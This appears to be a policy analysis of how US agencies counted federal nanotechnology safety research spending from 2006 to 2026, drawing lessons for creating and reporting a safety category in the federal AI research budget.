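The mislabeled projects that GAO found were only part of the dispute over fiscal year 2006. Officials, auditors and critics published figures for that year's nanotechnology risk research ranging from $12.8 million to $68 million, or about 1 to 5 percent of a total nanotechnology budget of roughly $1.3 billion. Critics said the official figures were inflated, which could mean that agencies had broken their own reporting rules, that the rules were too loose, or that the government had presented a sound count in a misleading way.

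The table below lists the figures from lowest to highest. Andrew Maynard of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies gave four of them in written testimony to the House Committee on Science and Technology in April 2008, after grading projects by their relevance to risk.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Millions of dollars | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynard | Highly relevant projects on the government's list | 12.8 | 1.0% |
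| Maynard | Highly relevant projects in his group's own inventory | 20.4 | 1.6% |
| Maynard | Highly or substantially relevant projects on the government's list | 28.9 | 2.2% |
| GAO | Projects mainly about risk at five agencies, after removing 22 mislabeled ones | 30.5 | 2.3% |
| Crosscut | Projects that agencies reported as mainly about risk | 37.7 | 2.9% |
| Maynard | Highly or substantially relevant projects in his group's own inventory | 37.8 | 2.9% |
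| 2008 research strategy | All projects that contribute to research on risk | 68 | 5.2% |

Two of these figures, $37.7 million and $37.8 million, are almost equal only by coincidence. They cover different projects, so neither confirms the other. Maynard's $37.8 million includes applications research with a substantial bearing on risk, such as work on delivering nanoparticles to tumors, while NIH kept its drug-delivery research out of the EHS category. Maynard's total leaves out a $4 million water purification center, which he gave a lower grade, but NSF reported water filter projects as EHS research.

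### How the government reached $68 million

The $68 million figure comes from the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Strategy for Nanotechnology-Related Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* (February 2008), which the agencies' working group on environmental and health implications prepared. The group had already listed the research regulators would need and wanted to see how much of it was under way, so OMB issued a one-time request for 2006 projects that "contribute to" five categories of risk research.

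The agencies reported 246 projects. Instruments and measurement methods received the most money, $26.6 million for 78 projects. Human health received $24.1 million for 100 projects, the environment $12.7 million for 49, and methods of managing risk $3.3 million for 14. Only five projects, worth $1.1 million, were on how people and the environment are exposed to nanomaterials. The total is $67.8 million. Nanowerk's *Strategy for nanotechnology-related environmental, health and safety research* (2008), a news item on the strategy's release, gives $64 million for the same 246 projects, possibly from an earlier count.

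"Contribute to" is a much looser test than the crosscut's requirement that a project be mainly about risk. According to the working group, the wider request mostly added the development of instruments that toxicologists might use and the part of medical research that tests whether a nanomaterial is toxic in the body. The head of the initiative's coordinating office later said that the crosscut covered 130 projects, so the request added about 116 entries and $30 million.

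Agencies were supposed to count only the relevant part of each project's funding, which staff estimated with a "best-guess estimate." If a program contributed to several categories, staff split it into separate entries whenever a component cost more than $50,000. They applied this apportionment to research with a much looser connection to risk.

Some of the connections were very loose. The list included an implantable recorder for studying sleep in mice, on the grounds that researchers could combine it with other techniques that "may involve nanoparticles like quantum dots." Two unrelated entries, one on cell cultures, had the same justification. Six NSF entries shared one sentence about measurement helping to detect nanomaterials. These included an undergraduate training program and the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, a large facility in Florida.

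The working group also noted that only one of the 78 measurement projects on the list fell outside its five priorities for measurement research, and took this as a sign that agencies had been working on the right problems all along. That conclusion is doubtful because the agencies had picked projects that seemed to contribute to the measurement category, and staff had then assigned each one to the closest priority. Few projects would fall outside the priorities under that procedure.

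### Maynard's four relevance tiers

Maynard had once co-chaired the same working group. His team at the Woodrow Wilson Center used the projects' published abstracts to sort the government's list into four tiers of relevance, rather than making a yes-or-no decision about each project. The table below summarizes his definition of each tier and gives the number of projects and yearly funding that his testimony lists for it.

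| Tier | Definition | Example | Projects listed | Funding listed (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | All or most of the work is explicitly about the health, environmental or safety implications of nanotechnology | Testing the toxicity of a particular nanomaterial | 69 | 11.0 |
| Substantial | Applications or basic research with substantial and explicit relevance to those implications | Instruments that serve both product development and hazard testing | 34 | 11.8 |
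| Some | Applications or basic research with some relevance | Drug research that also produces useful data on hazards | 99 | 64.8 |
| Marginal | Applications or basic research that adds slightly to knowledge of the risks | A new kind of electron microscopy that researchers also try out on risk questions | 41 | 50.4 |

The tiers have an advantage over a single total because readers can choose the definition of risk research that suits their purpose. A regulator who wants toxicity studies can look at the top tier, and an official planning laboratory equipment can include the instruments in the next one. The tiers also show how much of a large total is weakly related work. By Maynard's grading, 140 of the 243 projects in his tables had only some or marginal relevance.

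However, the project's account of its own results changed. In *Federal nanotech risk research plan still comes up short* (February 2008), its director, David Rejeski, said that 40 percent of the listed projects were highly relevant. In April Maynard told Congress that 62 of the 246, or 25 percent, were. The top two tiers together make up about 40 percent of the list, so Rejeski may have used "highly relevant" for both.

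Maynard's totals do not quite match his tables either. He reported 62 highly relevant projects worth $12.8 million, but the table for that tier lists 69 projects worth $11.0 million. He reported $28.9 million for the top two tiers combined, but the tables add up to $22.8 million. According to a note, some listed projects did not receive funding in 2006. That could explain the seven extra projects, but not the dollar gap, because leaving projects out cannot raise the total. His totals probably include estimates for some of the 16 top-tier projects that have no dollar figure. Readers cannot reproduce his numbers from the testimony alone, though he referred them to his group's online inventory for the underlying data.

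### Why Maynard's figure was so much lower than GAO's

Maynard put a project in his top tier if most of its work was about risk, which is close to the official primary-purpose test. Yet he found $12.8 million of such research, while GAO had accepted $30.5 million. The table compares the two results for the five agencies GAO audited, using funding figures from Maynard's tables.

| Agency | Projects GAO accepted | Amount (millions of dollars) | Projects in Maynard's top tier | Amount listed (millions of dollars) | Projects with no amount |
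|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 46 | 14.7 | 12 | 1.6 | 0 |
| NIH | 18 | 5.6 | 12 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Occupational safety institute | 21 | 4.2 | 21 | 4.9 | 0 |
| EPA | 10 | 3.6 | 10 | 1.3 | 0 |
| NIST | 2 | 2.4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 97 | 30.5 | 59 | 9.5 | 10 |

GAO and Maynard seem to have agreed completely on which EPA projects were relevant, but Maynard's amounts add up to about a third of GAO's. Seven of his ten estimates are close to $133,000, a third of $400,000, so he probably spread three-year grants evenly over their lifetimes. Three times his EPA total is $3.8 million, close to the $3.6 million the agency reported. If EPA committed the full amount of each grant in 2006, both figures are right, because Maynard's is an estimate of a typical year's research and the agency's is the new money it committed that year.

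Missing amounts explain the difference at NIST and probably much of it at NIH. Maynard's tables have no funding for any NIST project.

NSF accounts for more than three-fifths of the gap between the two totals, and the two reviews may really have disagreed about the relevance of its projects. GAO accepted 46 NSF projects, compared with 12 in Maynard's top tier. Maynard's group relied on abstracts, which may leave out routine safety tests. GAO also consulted agency officials, who had an interest in defending their labels, so it could have been too generous. GAO didn't publish its project-by-project decisions, so nobody can tell which NSF projects the two reviews disagreed about.

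Maynard was not consistently strict. The second most expensive project in his top tier, at $948,159 a year, was a program on asthma along the US-Mexican border. The tier also included a project on ultrafine particles and automobiles, one on the effects of joint replacements, and two social science projects on regulation and oversight. These five projects cost $2.2 million, a fifth of the funding listed in the tier. It is unclear from their titles whether they belonged there, and Maynard had deliberately included research that applied to nanoparticles from any source. But the social science projects would have fit better under the government's separate heading for societal questions.

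Maynard also counted the full yearly cost of each project, so his figures are not directly comparable with the government's. The funding listed in all four tiers adds up to about $138 million, twice the official $68 million for the same list. The magnet laboratory alone cost $28.6 million, more than the government reported for all 78 measurement projects, so the agencies must have counted only part of its cost, as they said they had.

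It is misleading to subtract Maynard's $12.8 million from $68 million and call the remaining $55 million padding, because some of it is real safety work inside larger projects. For example, if a tenth of the $64.8 million in the "some relevance" tier went to toxicity tests, that would be $6.5 million of risk research that his $12.8 million does not include.

### The comparison with Europe

Maynard told the House Committee on Science and Technology that Europe had spent $23.6 million on highly relevant research in 2006, nearly twice the American $12.8 million. Of the European total, $12.6 million came from the European Union's central funds and the rest from nine countries. He had applied the same grades to a list published by the European Commission.

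The comparison used a government list on each side, but Maynard knew that the American one was incomplete. His group's wider inventory had $20.4 million of highly relevant American research, including projects that the initiative had missed. Europe spent only 16 percent more than that. It would have been safer to claim only that Europe was somewhat ahead, especially since the European amounts were estimates for the calendar year rather than the US fiscal year.

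The official claim was no better supported. The working group wrote in the strategy that the United States appeared to invest substantially more than other economies, including the European Union and its member states, but it gave no foreign figures. The wider inventory suggests that the government had undercounted some of its own best research. Critics thought the government's list was far too long, yet it omitted projects that accounted for more than a third of the highly relevant funding in the inventory.

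### The National Research Council's review and the initiative's reply

The initiative had asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to review the strategy. The council's committee released its report in December 2008. In the chapter titled National Academies' *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy*, the committee found that most of the 246 projects either studied basic nanoscience with no explicit connection to risk or developed applications. It called the government's assessment based on those projects "highly misleading."

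The committee was less concerned with the $68 million total than with how the working group had used the list. The group had compared the projects with its research priorities to find gaps, but it had not explained what the projects would reveal about risk. A priority could look well covered because many projects were related to it, even if none would answer a regulator's question. The committee also objected that the strategy implied current spending was sufficient without including an estimate of the resources needed. The working group had written that gaps in research for regulators should not be filled at the expense of "broad-based fundamental research."

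Outside witnesses were harsher. Carolyn Cairns of Consumers Union told the committee that agencies had "shoe-horned" some projects into relevance. William Kojola, an industrial hygienist at the AFL-CIO labor federation, thought the strategy was essentially a list of agency projects assembled to look like a strategy.

The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office replied on January 5, 2009, in its *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review*. It quoted the committee's summary, which described the use of the 2006 projects as "probably the greatest deficiency" in the strategy, and asked for corrections on several points. The office argued that for many of the projects, agencies had counted only a small percentage of the budget, such as the cost of toxicity tests for a new cancer treatment. It said that excluding those tests would make the total less accurate, because they produce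 knowledge about harm that the FDA needs before it can approve a treatment.

Maynard's amounts support the first part of this reply. Six large cancer programs on the list together cost about $22.1 million a year. If agencies had counted these programs in full, only $2 million of the $24.1 million for human health would have been left for the other 94 projects. The second part is also reasonable, because a toxicity test is research on harm whether a cancer researcher or a toxicologist runs it.

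But this defense works best for medicine, where projects have a separable safety component. It is much weaker for basic physics and measurement, which made up a large part of the biggest category. Counting a small percentage of a magnet laboratory's budget does not explain how that work relates to nanomaterial risks. The office asked the committee to say more about the relevance of measurement research but gave no examples in its own letter.

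The office was more convincing on two other complaints. Committee members had suggested that existing projects shaped the government's priorities, but the office pointed out that it had published them in 2006 and 2007, before the project data were available. The report also implied that the government had counted "hundreds of millions of dollars" of extremely high-resolution instruments as risk research, but the whole measurement category was only $26.6 million.

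The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Statement in Response to NRC Report* (February 2009) repeated that the agencies disagreed with several of the committee's conclusions. As evidence of the government's commitment, it said that agencies had invested at least $58.6 million in EHS research in 2008. This is the crosscut figure, which uses the narrower definition. By that definition, spending had risen by $21 million since 2006, but comparing the figure with the $68 million for 2006 would wrongly suggest a fall of $9 million.

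### Which charge holds against which figure

The $37.7 million was incorrectly reported, as charged, because it included $6.5 million in mislabeled projects, though there is no evidence that agencies mislabeled them on purpose. It also left out FDA's research, so the true amount was probably somewhat more than $31 million. Much of the difference between the crosscut and Maynard's $12.8 million comes from how he estimated the funding, so his figure does not show that the crosscut was wrong by a factor of three.

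The same charge does not hold for the $68 million. OMB had asked for projects that contributed to risk research, and the agencies supplied them. Maynard himself told Congress that every project on the list had some relevance and that the initiative "was right to list them." A broad list is useful for planning because toxicologists need to know which instruments other scientists are developing. But the definition was too loose to measure spending on risk. Agency staff had only a best guess to separate the relevant part of a project from the rest, so they could include almost any work on nanoscale measurement.

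The strategy presented the $68 million misleadingly, and this is the best-supported complaint about the figure. Its summary first gives $254 million for 2005 through 2009 for research "primarily aimed at" understanding risk. A few paragraphs later, it gives the $68 million for 2006 without mentioning that the definition has changed, then concludes that the government was supporting "more EHS research than has been previously identified." The strategy explains the two definitions on page 6 and gives further details on pages 55 and 56. Denison (2008), in *NNI's new strategy*, welcomed the detailed project list but complained that the initiative had buried this disclaimer in the fine print while featuring the total in the summary and press release.

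In a draft of its summary dated January 31, 2008, the National Nanotechnology Initiative left blanks for two amounts covering 2006 through 2008, one for research primarily aimed at risk and another for additional relevant research. The published summary gives the first amount but describes the second only as "a significant amount of additional investment." Giving both would have been clearer. For 2006, the summary could have said that agencies spent about $38 million on projects mainly about risk and another $30 million on parts of other projects that might help.

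The government had both numbers when it published the strategy. In a cover letter, OSTP director Marburger wrote that the $76 million requested for 2009 was double the actual spending in 2006, so he was using the figure of about $38 million. Measured from $68 million, the increase would have been only about 12 percent. The letter was accurate, because Marburger explained that the request excluded much measurement research and basic biology. But the full document used the smaller 2006 figure where officials wanted to show rapid growth and the larger one where they wanted to show how much research was under way.

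Maynard was therefore right to call the $68 million misleading, but his own $12.8 million was a rough, low estimate of what the government had spent on risk. Both he and Denison asked for the funding figures for each project. Denison pointed out that the initiative must have had them, since it had added them up. The agencies had already estimated how much of each project was relevant to risk, but they published only the totals, so outsiders could not check whether the magnet laboratory had added $10,000 or several million dollars.

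## Publishing project lists and keeping the figures comparable over time

The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Listing of FY 2009 nanotechnology-related environmental, health, and safety research projects* gives the magnet laboratory's contribution as $750,000, for an instrument that analyzes small samples of potentially toxic nanomaterials. Maynard had put the whole laboratory's 2006 cost at $28.6 million. If the agencies counted the laboratory the same way in both years, they included less than 3 percent of its cost, which supports the coordination office's defense of the $68 million.

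A published total doesn't show why it changed. A $10 million increase may come from new research, a looser definition or a grant entered twice. Readers who have the list of projects and their amounts can remove the ones that don't belong and add up the rest.

### The 2009 project list

OMB asked the agencies for details of the EHS projects they had funded in 2009, and the agencies' working group used the answers to write the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Environmental, Health, and Safety Research Strategy* (2011). Teams with more than 70 members from 12 agencies sorted the projects by research need and removed those they considered "not EHS research." The strategy's tables add up to 248 projects and $103.4 million.

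For each project, the list gives the agency, a title or short description, the amount, and whether government or outside researchers did the work. It has no grant numbers, abstracts or dates. The 2006 list linked each project to an abstract, as Denison noted, but gave no amounts. An outsider needs both the abstract and the amount to judge whether a project belongs in the category and how much difference it makes.

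The amounts need checking. The largest entry is $14.4 million from EPA for the Center for the Environmental Implications of Nanotechnology, although EPA had requested only $14.9 million that year for all its nanotechnology research. The EPA projects on the list total about $29.6 million, twice the request. Some entries probably give the full value of multi-year grants, but readers can't confirm this because the list gives no dates.

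Some titles also appear more than once. An NSF project on chemistry at interfaces is listed at $2.0 million and again at $5.2 million. An NIH project on the toxicity of carbon nanomaterials appears three times, at $270,000, $250,000 and $123,000. Grant numbers would help readers tell whether these are separate awards or parts of one award.

Other entries look like applications research. The Defense Department's two largest projects, for a bioartificial kidney and for better diagnosis and therapy, total $5.0 million, although the department had requested only $1.8 million for EHS research. Part of that $5.0 million may have paid for toxicity tests, but the project titles don't show it.

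The initiative later corrected the list, disqualifying three health projects and raising the total for research on workplace exposure from $1,267,000 to $1,634,000. The correction notes are undated, so someone who had used the earlier figures could not tell when they changed.

The 2009 list came from a special request, and the yearly supplement has not replaced it. In the edition for 2026, the National Science and Technology Council calls its examples of agency work "an illustrative sampling, not a comprehensive list."

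### Why the list and the crosscut differ

As in 2006, the special request used a wider definition than the crosscut, adding measurement research and medical safety tests. But this time it left out projects on reducing risks, which the crosscut includes, so each set includes projects that the other doesn't.

The President had requested $76.4 million for the crosscut's EHS category in 2009, and the agencies separately reported another $12 million of stimulus money. The sum, $88.4 million, is $15.0 million less than the list's total, which also includes stimulus money. The comparison is approximate because the agencies may have spent more or less than the President requested.

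Officials attribute the difference to the wider definition, but the $14.4 million entry for the EPA center is almost as large as the whole difference. If most of that money was for later years, the two totals for 2009 were close despite their different definitions. Readers can see this possibility from the list, but it lacks the dates they would need to check it.

The working group also used the project data to sort the 2006 projects into its new categories, so that it could compare the two years.

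| Category | 2006 projects | 2006 funding (millions of dollars) | 2009 projects | 2009 funding (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 78 | 26.5 | 42 | 11.3 |
| Human exposure | 5 | 1.1 | 14 | 3.3 |
| Human health | 100 | 24.0 | 117 | 41.6 |
| Environment | 49 | 11.7 | 54 | 43.7 |
| Risk assessment and management | 14 | 3.3 | 21 | 3.5 |
| Total | 246 | 66.6 | 248 | 103.4 |

This was good practice, and it was possible only because the group had the individual projects. But it did not make the two years fully comparable. Measurement funding appears to have fallen by more than half, although experts told the National Nanotechnology Initiative that research on measurement tools had been increasing. The strategy attributes part of the fall to the reorganized category. Reported funding for research on how nanomaterials move through the body dropped by $5.1 million because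 agencies changed how they reported medical projects. The strategy also warns against comparing the new research centers' funding in the environment category with the 2006 totals.

The wide count is therefore a poor measure of growth. It rose by 55 percent from 2006 to 2009, while the narrower crosscut more than doubled, even using the 2009 request, which excludes the stimulus money.

### The OECD database and NIH's automated search

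The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened an international project database in 2009. Nanowerk (2009) reported that the OECD had transferred in the projects from the Woodrow Wilson Center's inventory, which Maynard had used for his relevance tiers, and that national delegations were updating them and adding more.

Each record could hold more information than an entry on the American list. According to InterNano, an information service on nanomanufacturing, the database covered funding, project summaries, investigators and outcomes, with links to further information. PCI Magazine's *OECD Provides Database on Safety of Nanomaterials* adds that it included planned research as well as current and completed projects. Listing planned research is useful to scientists looking for collaborators, but anyone adding up spending would have to separate planned spending from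 money already committed.

The database also relied on what delegations reported, so a country that reported carefully could appear to fund more safety research than one that did not. By May 2010 the OECD was calling the database "former Project one" and had combined the work on it with a project on research strategies. The database may have stayed open, but about a year after its launch the work was no longer a separate project.

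NIH's keyword search belongs to a system called Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization, which produces yearly spending totals for many subjects. NIH publishes the grants counted in those totals. The search is part of NIH's regular reporting, unlike the special requests of 2006 and 2009, and it applies the same rule to every grant.

GAO found that a consistent rule can still miss relevant work. NIH's subject categories also overlap, so a cancer grant that uses nanoparticles can count under both cancer and nanotechnology. This overlap is reasonable for someone looking up a subject, but the component areas in the crosscut have to add up to one total. A public list of nanotechnology grants does not show which ones NIH reported as EHS research.

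Automated sorting can make totals hard to compare over time, because a new key word can raise the total without any new research. NIH could measure the effect by running the old and new searches on the same year's grants and publishing both results.

### The safety share from 2006 to 2026

The table combines the earlier crosscut figures with later ones. Most of the later figures come from two editions of the yearly supplement, the one for 2026 and the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2013 Budget*.

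| Fiscal year | Type of figure | Safety category (millions of dollars) | Nanotechnology total (millions of dollars) | Share | Name of category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Actual | 37.7 | about 1,300 | 3% | EHS |
| 2009 | Request | 76.4 | 1,527.0 | 5.0% | EHS |
| 2010 | Actual | 90.2 | about 1,900 | 5% | EHS |
| 2011 | Actual | 88.0 | 1,847.3 | 4.8% | EHS |
| 2012 | Estimate | 102.7 | 1,696.9 | 6.1% | EHS |
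| 2013 | Request | 105.4 | 1,767.0 | 6.0% | EHS |
| 2024 | Actual | 53.9 | 2,248.3 | 2.4% | Responsible development |
| 2025 | Estimate | 49.1 | 2,122.4 | 2.3% | Responsible development |
| 2026 | Request | 15.5 | 1,449.1 | 1.1% | Responsible development |

The $2.2 million fall from 2010 to 2011 is too small to interpret, because GAO found that the 2010 figures mixed different budget measures. The jump to 6.1 percent in 2012 also needs caution. Reported safety money rose, but more than a third of the increase in the share came from a $150 million fall in the nanotechnology total.

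That total was an estimate. The National Science and Technology Council warned in the 2013 edition that estimates for agencies such as the Departments of Defense and Energy are sometimes well below their actual spending. Neither department spent much on EHS research, so underestimating their budgets makes the safety share look too high. If the Defense Department had spent as much on nanotechnology in 2012 as in 2011, the share would have been 5.8 percent.

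NSF and NIST accounted for more than four-fifths of the planned growth in EHS funding from 2011 to 2013. GAO had questioned a larger share of EHS money at these two agencies than at any others, so part of the increase may have come from labeling projects as EHS too generously. The council correctly calculated that the 2013 request was almost 20 percent higher than actual spending in 2011, but this compares planned funding with money already spent.

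By 2024 the reported amount was 39 percent lower than in 2011, before adjusting for inflation. The nanotechnology total grew over the same period, so the amount's share of it fell by half. These two editions don't show when the decline began.

### What changed besides the name

The first major revision of the budget categories after 2007 took effect with the figures for fiscal year 2013. The agencies replaced most of the old categories but kept EHS, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Program Component Area*, which lists the categories and the years they cover. The 2013 request had still used the eight old categories, so figures for that year exist under both schemes.

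The series looked continuous because the EHS category kept its name, even though the separate category for education and societal dimensions had ended. The new scheme also had headings for "signature initiatives," joint efforts on selected topics. One of these covered both sensors that use nanotechnology and sensors that detect nanomaterials, so an agency might have moved an EHS project on detecting nanoparticles there without changing the research. Another initiative, on water, had its own heading from 2016 and suited filter research better than EHS did.

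The second revision replaced EHS with "responsible development." The initiative still listed EHS as a current category after closing some others in 2020, so the change came between then and the 2024 figures. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Program Component Area (PCA) Definitions*, the new area also includes ethical, legal and social questions, along with research integrity and reproducibility. Research no longer has to be "primarily" about risk to count.

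So the $53.9 million for 2024 covers more subjects than the $88.0 million for 2011, and the agencies' spending on EHS research alone may have been even lower. The new name is also less precise. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's 2011 strategy used "responsible development" to include cleaning polluted soil and supplying clean water, which are applications. The current definition does not name that work, but it refers to "efforts to benefit society," which a manager could read broadly.

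Adding education to the safety category in both years allows a rough comparison. In 2011 the agencies reported $125.5 million for EHS, education and societal dimensions, or 6.8 percent of the total. In 2024 they reported $80.5 million for responsible development and education, or 3.6 percent. The subjects don't match exactly, but they are close enough to show that merging the categories did not cause the decline.

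Part of it seems to be FDA relabeling its research. In 2011 the agency reported all $9.9 million of its nanotechnology research as EHS. By 2024 its nanotechnology total had risen to $12.4 million, but it put only $1.7 million under responsible development and divided the rest between foundational research and applications. If FDA had still counted all its nanotechnology research as EHS, the government's safety total for 2024 would have been $64.6 million, or 2.9 percent. FDA's newer figures may be more accurate, since GAO had doubted whether some of its projects were mainly about risk, but they are not comparable with the old ones.

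The change at EPA looks more like a real cut. EPA put all its nanotechnology money in the safety category in both years, and the amount fell from $17.4 million to $4.3 million. Moving projects to another component area cannot explain the drop, although EPA could have stopped describing some of its research as nanotechnology.

The total used to calculate the safety share also changed. The National Science and Technology Council notes that NASA's recent figures include work by its science directorate that earlier reports left out. NASA reported no safety spending, so the addition slightly lowers the government-wide share. Removing NASA altogether would raise the 2024 share only from 2.4 to 2.5 percent.

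All three years in that edition use the same areas, so a new definition does not explain the fall from 2024 to the 2026 request. The 2025 figures may be less informative than they look, because NIH and NSF each reported the same amount for responsible development as in 2024, even though NSF's nanotechnology total fell by 11 percent. The two agencies may have carried the old amounts forward until better figures were available.

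### Whether the reporting continues

In 2023 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended that the government consider ending the yearly supplement and the outside reviews that the nanotechnology act requires (ExecutiveGov, 2023). The supplement continued, and the edition for the 2025 budget came out on December 19, 2024, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's notice *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden's 2025 Budget*. The next came out on April 9, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NNI Publishes Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), and was still the newest on the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget Supplements* page at the end of August 2026.

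The coordination office was also still operating in 2026. The latest supplement lists an official from the office as executive secretary of the nanotechnology subcommittee, and the office's staff also support the agencies' joint work on microelectronics.

The figures now arrive much later, however. The White House science adviser sent Congress the 2013 supplement two days after the President's budget request. The 2025 and 2026 editions each appeared after the fiscal year had begun, so Congress had less chance to use them in deciding that year's budget.

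### Rules for a usable series

An agency that publishes a safety total should list the projects behind it on the same day. Each entry needs a permanent grant number, a link to the abstract, the start and end dates, and the amount counted for that year. For a project that only partly concerns risk, the entry should also give the full cost and explain why the agency counted the share it did. With this information, a reader could check the EPA center's $14.4 million in a few minutes.

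The definition should stay the same for as long as possible. If it has to change, the agencies should recalculate the earlier years from their project lists, or at least report one year under both definitions. Suppose a category totals $90 million in one year under the old definition and $70 million under the new one, then $77 million the next year under the new definition. A table that switches definitions between the two years would show a 14 percent fall, even though funding under the new definition rose by 10 percent. In nanotechnology, fiscal year 2013 would have been a natural year to report under both definitions.

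Every definition and correction should have a date, and the old versions should remain online. The initiative's current definitions page has no date, so a reader can't tell from it which years the definitions cover. Changes in which agencies or offices report should also be dated, because adding NASA's science directorate changes which spending is counted even though the definition of safety research stays the same.

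The publisher should list requests, estimates and actual spending in separate columns, and replace each estimate when the final figure arrives. Every percentage should appear with both amounts used to calculate it. For example, the safety share rose to 6.1 percent in 2012 while the nanotechnology total was shrinking, so the percentage alone overstates the growth in safety spending.

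## Drafting a safety category for the federal AI research budget

The government already publishes a crosscut for AI research, so a safety category can go in an existing table. The table comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research much as the nanotechnology initiative coordinates nanotechnology research. According to NITRD, an executive order on AI required a standard way of accounting for AI research. The agencies responded by creating an AI program component area, starting with the fiscal year 2020 budget request, and by counting AI work they had reported under other areas.

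### What the AI crosscut shows now

The latest edition of NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) divides federal computing research into 12 component areas. It gives one funding amount for the AI area and another for AI work in the other 11.

| Millions of dollars | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI component area | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
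| AI work in other areas | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| Total | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

None of the tables has a line for safety research. The closest is a paragraph on the "security and resilience of AI systems," one of six focus areas within the AI component area. It covers research on making AI systems easier to interpret and control and on protecting them against attacks, but gives no dollar figure. Other work that might count as safety research is scattered through the remaining focus areas, such as robustness, which is listed with efficiency in a paragraph on next-generation AI.

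The wording has also changed. The definition NITRD gave agencies for compiling the 2026 figures includes "ensuring safety and security" and research on ethical, legal and societal implications, but the description of the AI area published with the figures omits both phrases. A reader can't tell whether the agencies are funding the same projects as before.

In some ways this crosscut is better than the nanotechnology one. It labels the 2024 figures as budget authority and marks supplemental funds in footnotes. The agencies also have written rules for projects that could fit two areas. For example, general research on machine vision goes under AI, while research on a robot that uses machine vision goes under robotics.

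The count of AI work in other areas is less reliable. In NSF's 2024 figures, AI makes up almost exactly 50 percent of robotics research, 40 percent of human-computer interaction, 30 percent of data management and 20 percent of networked physical systems. Adding up project budgets would be unlikely to produce such round percentages, so NSF staff probably estimated one for each area. NIH's percentages are not round, but they barely change. AI makes up 40.3 percent of its data management research in all three years, which suggests that NIH applied its 2024 share to the later figures. Together the two agencies account for 69 percent of the $988.8 million.

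Estimates like these may be good enough for a broad AI total, but not for safety research. Safety research could easily be 3 or 4 percent of an area, which an official rounding to the nearest 10 percent would report as zero.

The figures are also late. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, complained that federal AI research money was hard to track because of a lack of standardized and timely reporting (SCSP, 2024). The 2026 supplement came out a year after the budget request it accompanies.

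### Who wants to copy the earlier programs

The genome precedent has attracted more interest than the nanotechnology one. In 2025 the sociologist Alondra Nelson proposed in *Science* that AI should have its own version of the ELSI program. Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025) summarizes the proposal's four principles: integrating ethics research with the technical work, funding it steadily, involving communities, and gathering rigorous evidence. Nelson's reasons include harmful therapy chatbots and wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, which she sees as signs of missing safeguards rather than isolated technical failures.

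Steady funding is the principle a budget category could serve most directly. Community involvement is harder to secure by setting aside a percentage of the budget, and the genome program had a mixed record of getting research into policy.

Lilian Coral had argued more broadly in Stanford Social Innovation Review for an international AI project modeled on the Human Genome Project, with a public language model and money for ethical and legal research. Coral also thought governments were concentrating too much on risk. The article first describes the genome rule as a requirement to spend 5 percent and later as an allocation of "up to 5 percent." In a statute, "up to" would turn the minimum into a maximum.

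Writers on other technologies have borrowed the rule too. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* proposes reserving 5 percent of geoengineering research money for ELSI studies, but says these studies must be independent. It cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argued that placing the ELSI program within the genome project ruled out truly independent criticism.

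The nanotechnology budget category seems to have had few advocates in the AI debate. Andrew Maynard, who graded the nanotechnology projects by relevance, did return to the subject in 2023. *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, which he wrote with a coauthor, describes how early work on nanotechnology dealt with tangible health and environmental risks as well as speculative ones, and draws lessons from it for AI.

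Bills in the current Congress approach AI safety in other ways. H.R. 6402 concerns grants for safe AI research. Congress would receive a detailed proposal with a budget and timeline within a year, according to *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants*, an unofficial summary on congress.wiki. In June 2026, the House science committee advanced another bill, which AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) describes as establishing a center for research, development and evaluation of AI systems. A grant program or a center would give safety research an institutional base, but Congress would still need a crosscut to see what other agencies spend on it.

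### Report or reserve

Congress should require every agency to report its safety research before setting a government-wide minimum percentage. With the present tables, nobody can say whether a 5 percent minimum would double current spending or fall below it. A minimum would also give agencies a reason to relabel projects before anyone had a reliable starting figure.

The best argument against waiting is that AI changes quickly, so two years of reporting followed by a year of legislation would be a long delay. Congress could avoid most of it by reserving money at one agency immediately while the others only report. NSF is a natural candidate because its request for the AI component area is $412.0 million, 5 percent of which would be $20.6 million. A fixed dollar amount would be safer than a percentage, since NSF's AI area would shrink by a quarter under the 2026 request.

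The reserved money should have its own grant competition and staff, as the ELSI program does. The ELSI program depends on its funder, and to avoid repeating that, Congress could have someone outside the agency's AI programs make the final choice of grants.

H.R. 6402 suggests a better way to set the amount of funding than picking a round number. Outside experts could list the research needed, estimate its cost and give Congress a budget to accept or reject. The nanotechnology agencies never produced such an estimate.

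### The base

Writers still disagree about which budget the genome rule's percentage applies to. Coral describes it as the annual budget of the whole genome project, while *The expanding global genomics landscape*, an article on national genomics programs, calls it the institute's research budget. An AI rule could be similarly ambiguous, because the NITRD tables contain at least four possible bases. The table below shows what a 10 percent minimum would require under each in the 2026 request.

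| Base | Amount (millions of dollars) | 10 percent (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| AI component area, without the Department of War | 1,251.9 | 125.2 |
| AI component area, all agencies | 1,834.0 | 183.4 |
| AI work in all areas, without the Department of War | 2,186.7 | 218.7 |
| AI work in all areas, all agencies | 2,822.8 | 282.3 |

The largest requirement is more than twice the smallest, and a law that specified only "10 percent of federal AI research" could mean any of them.

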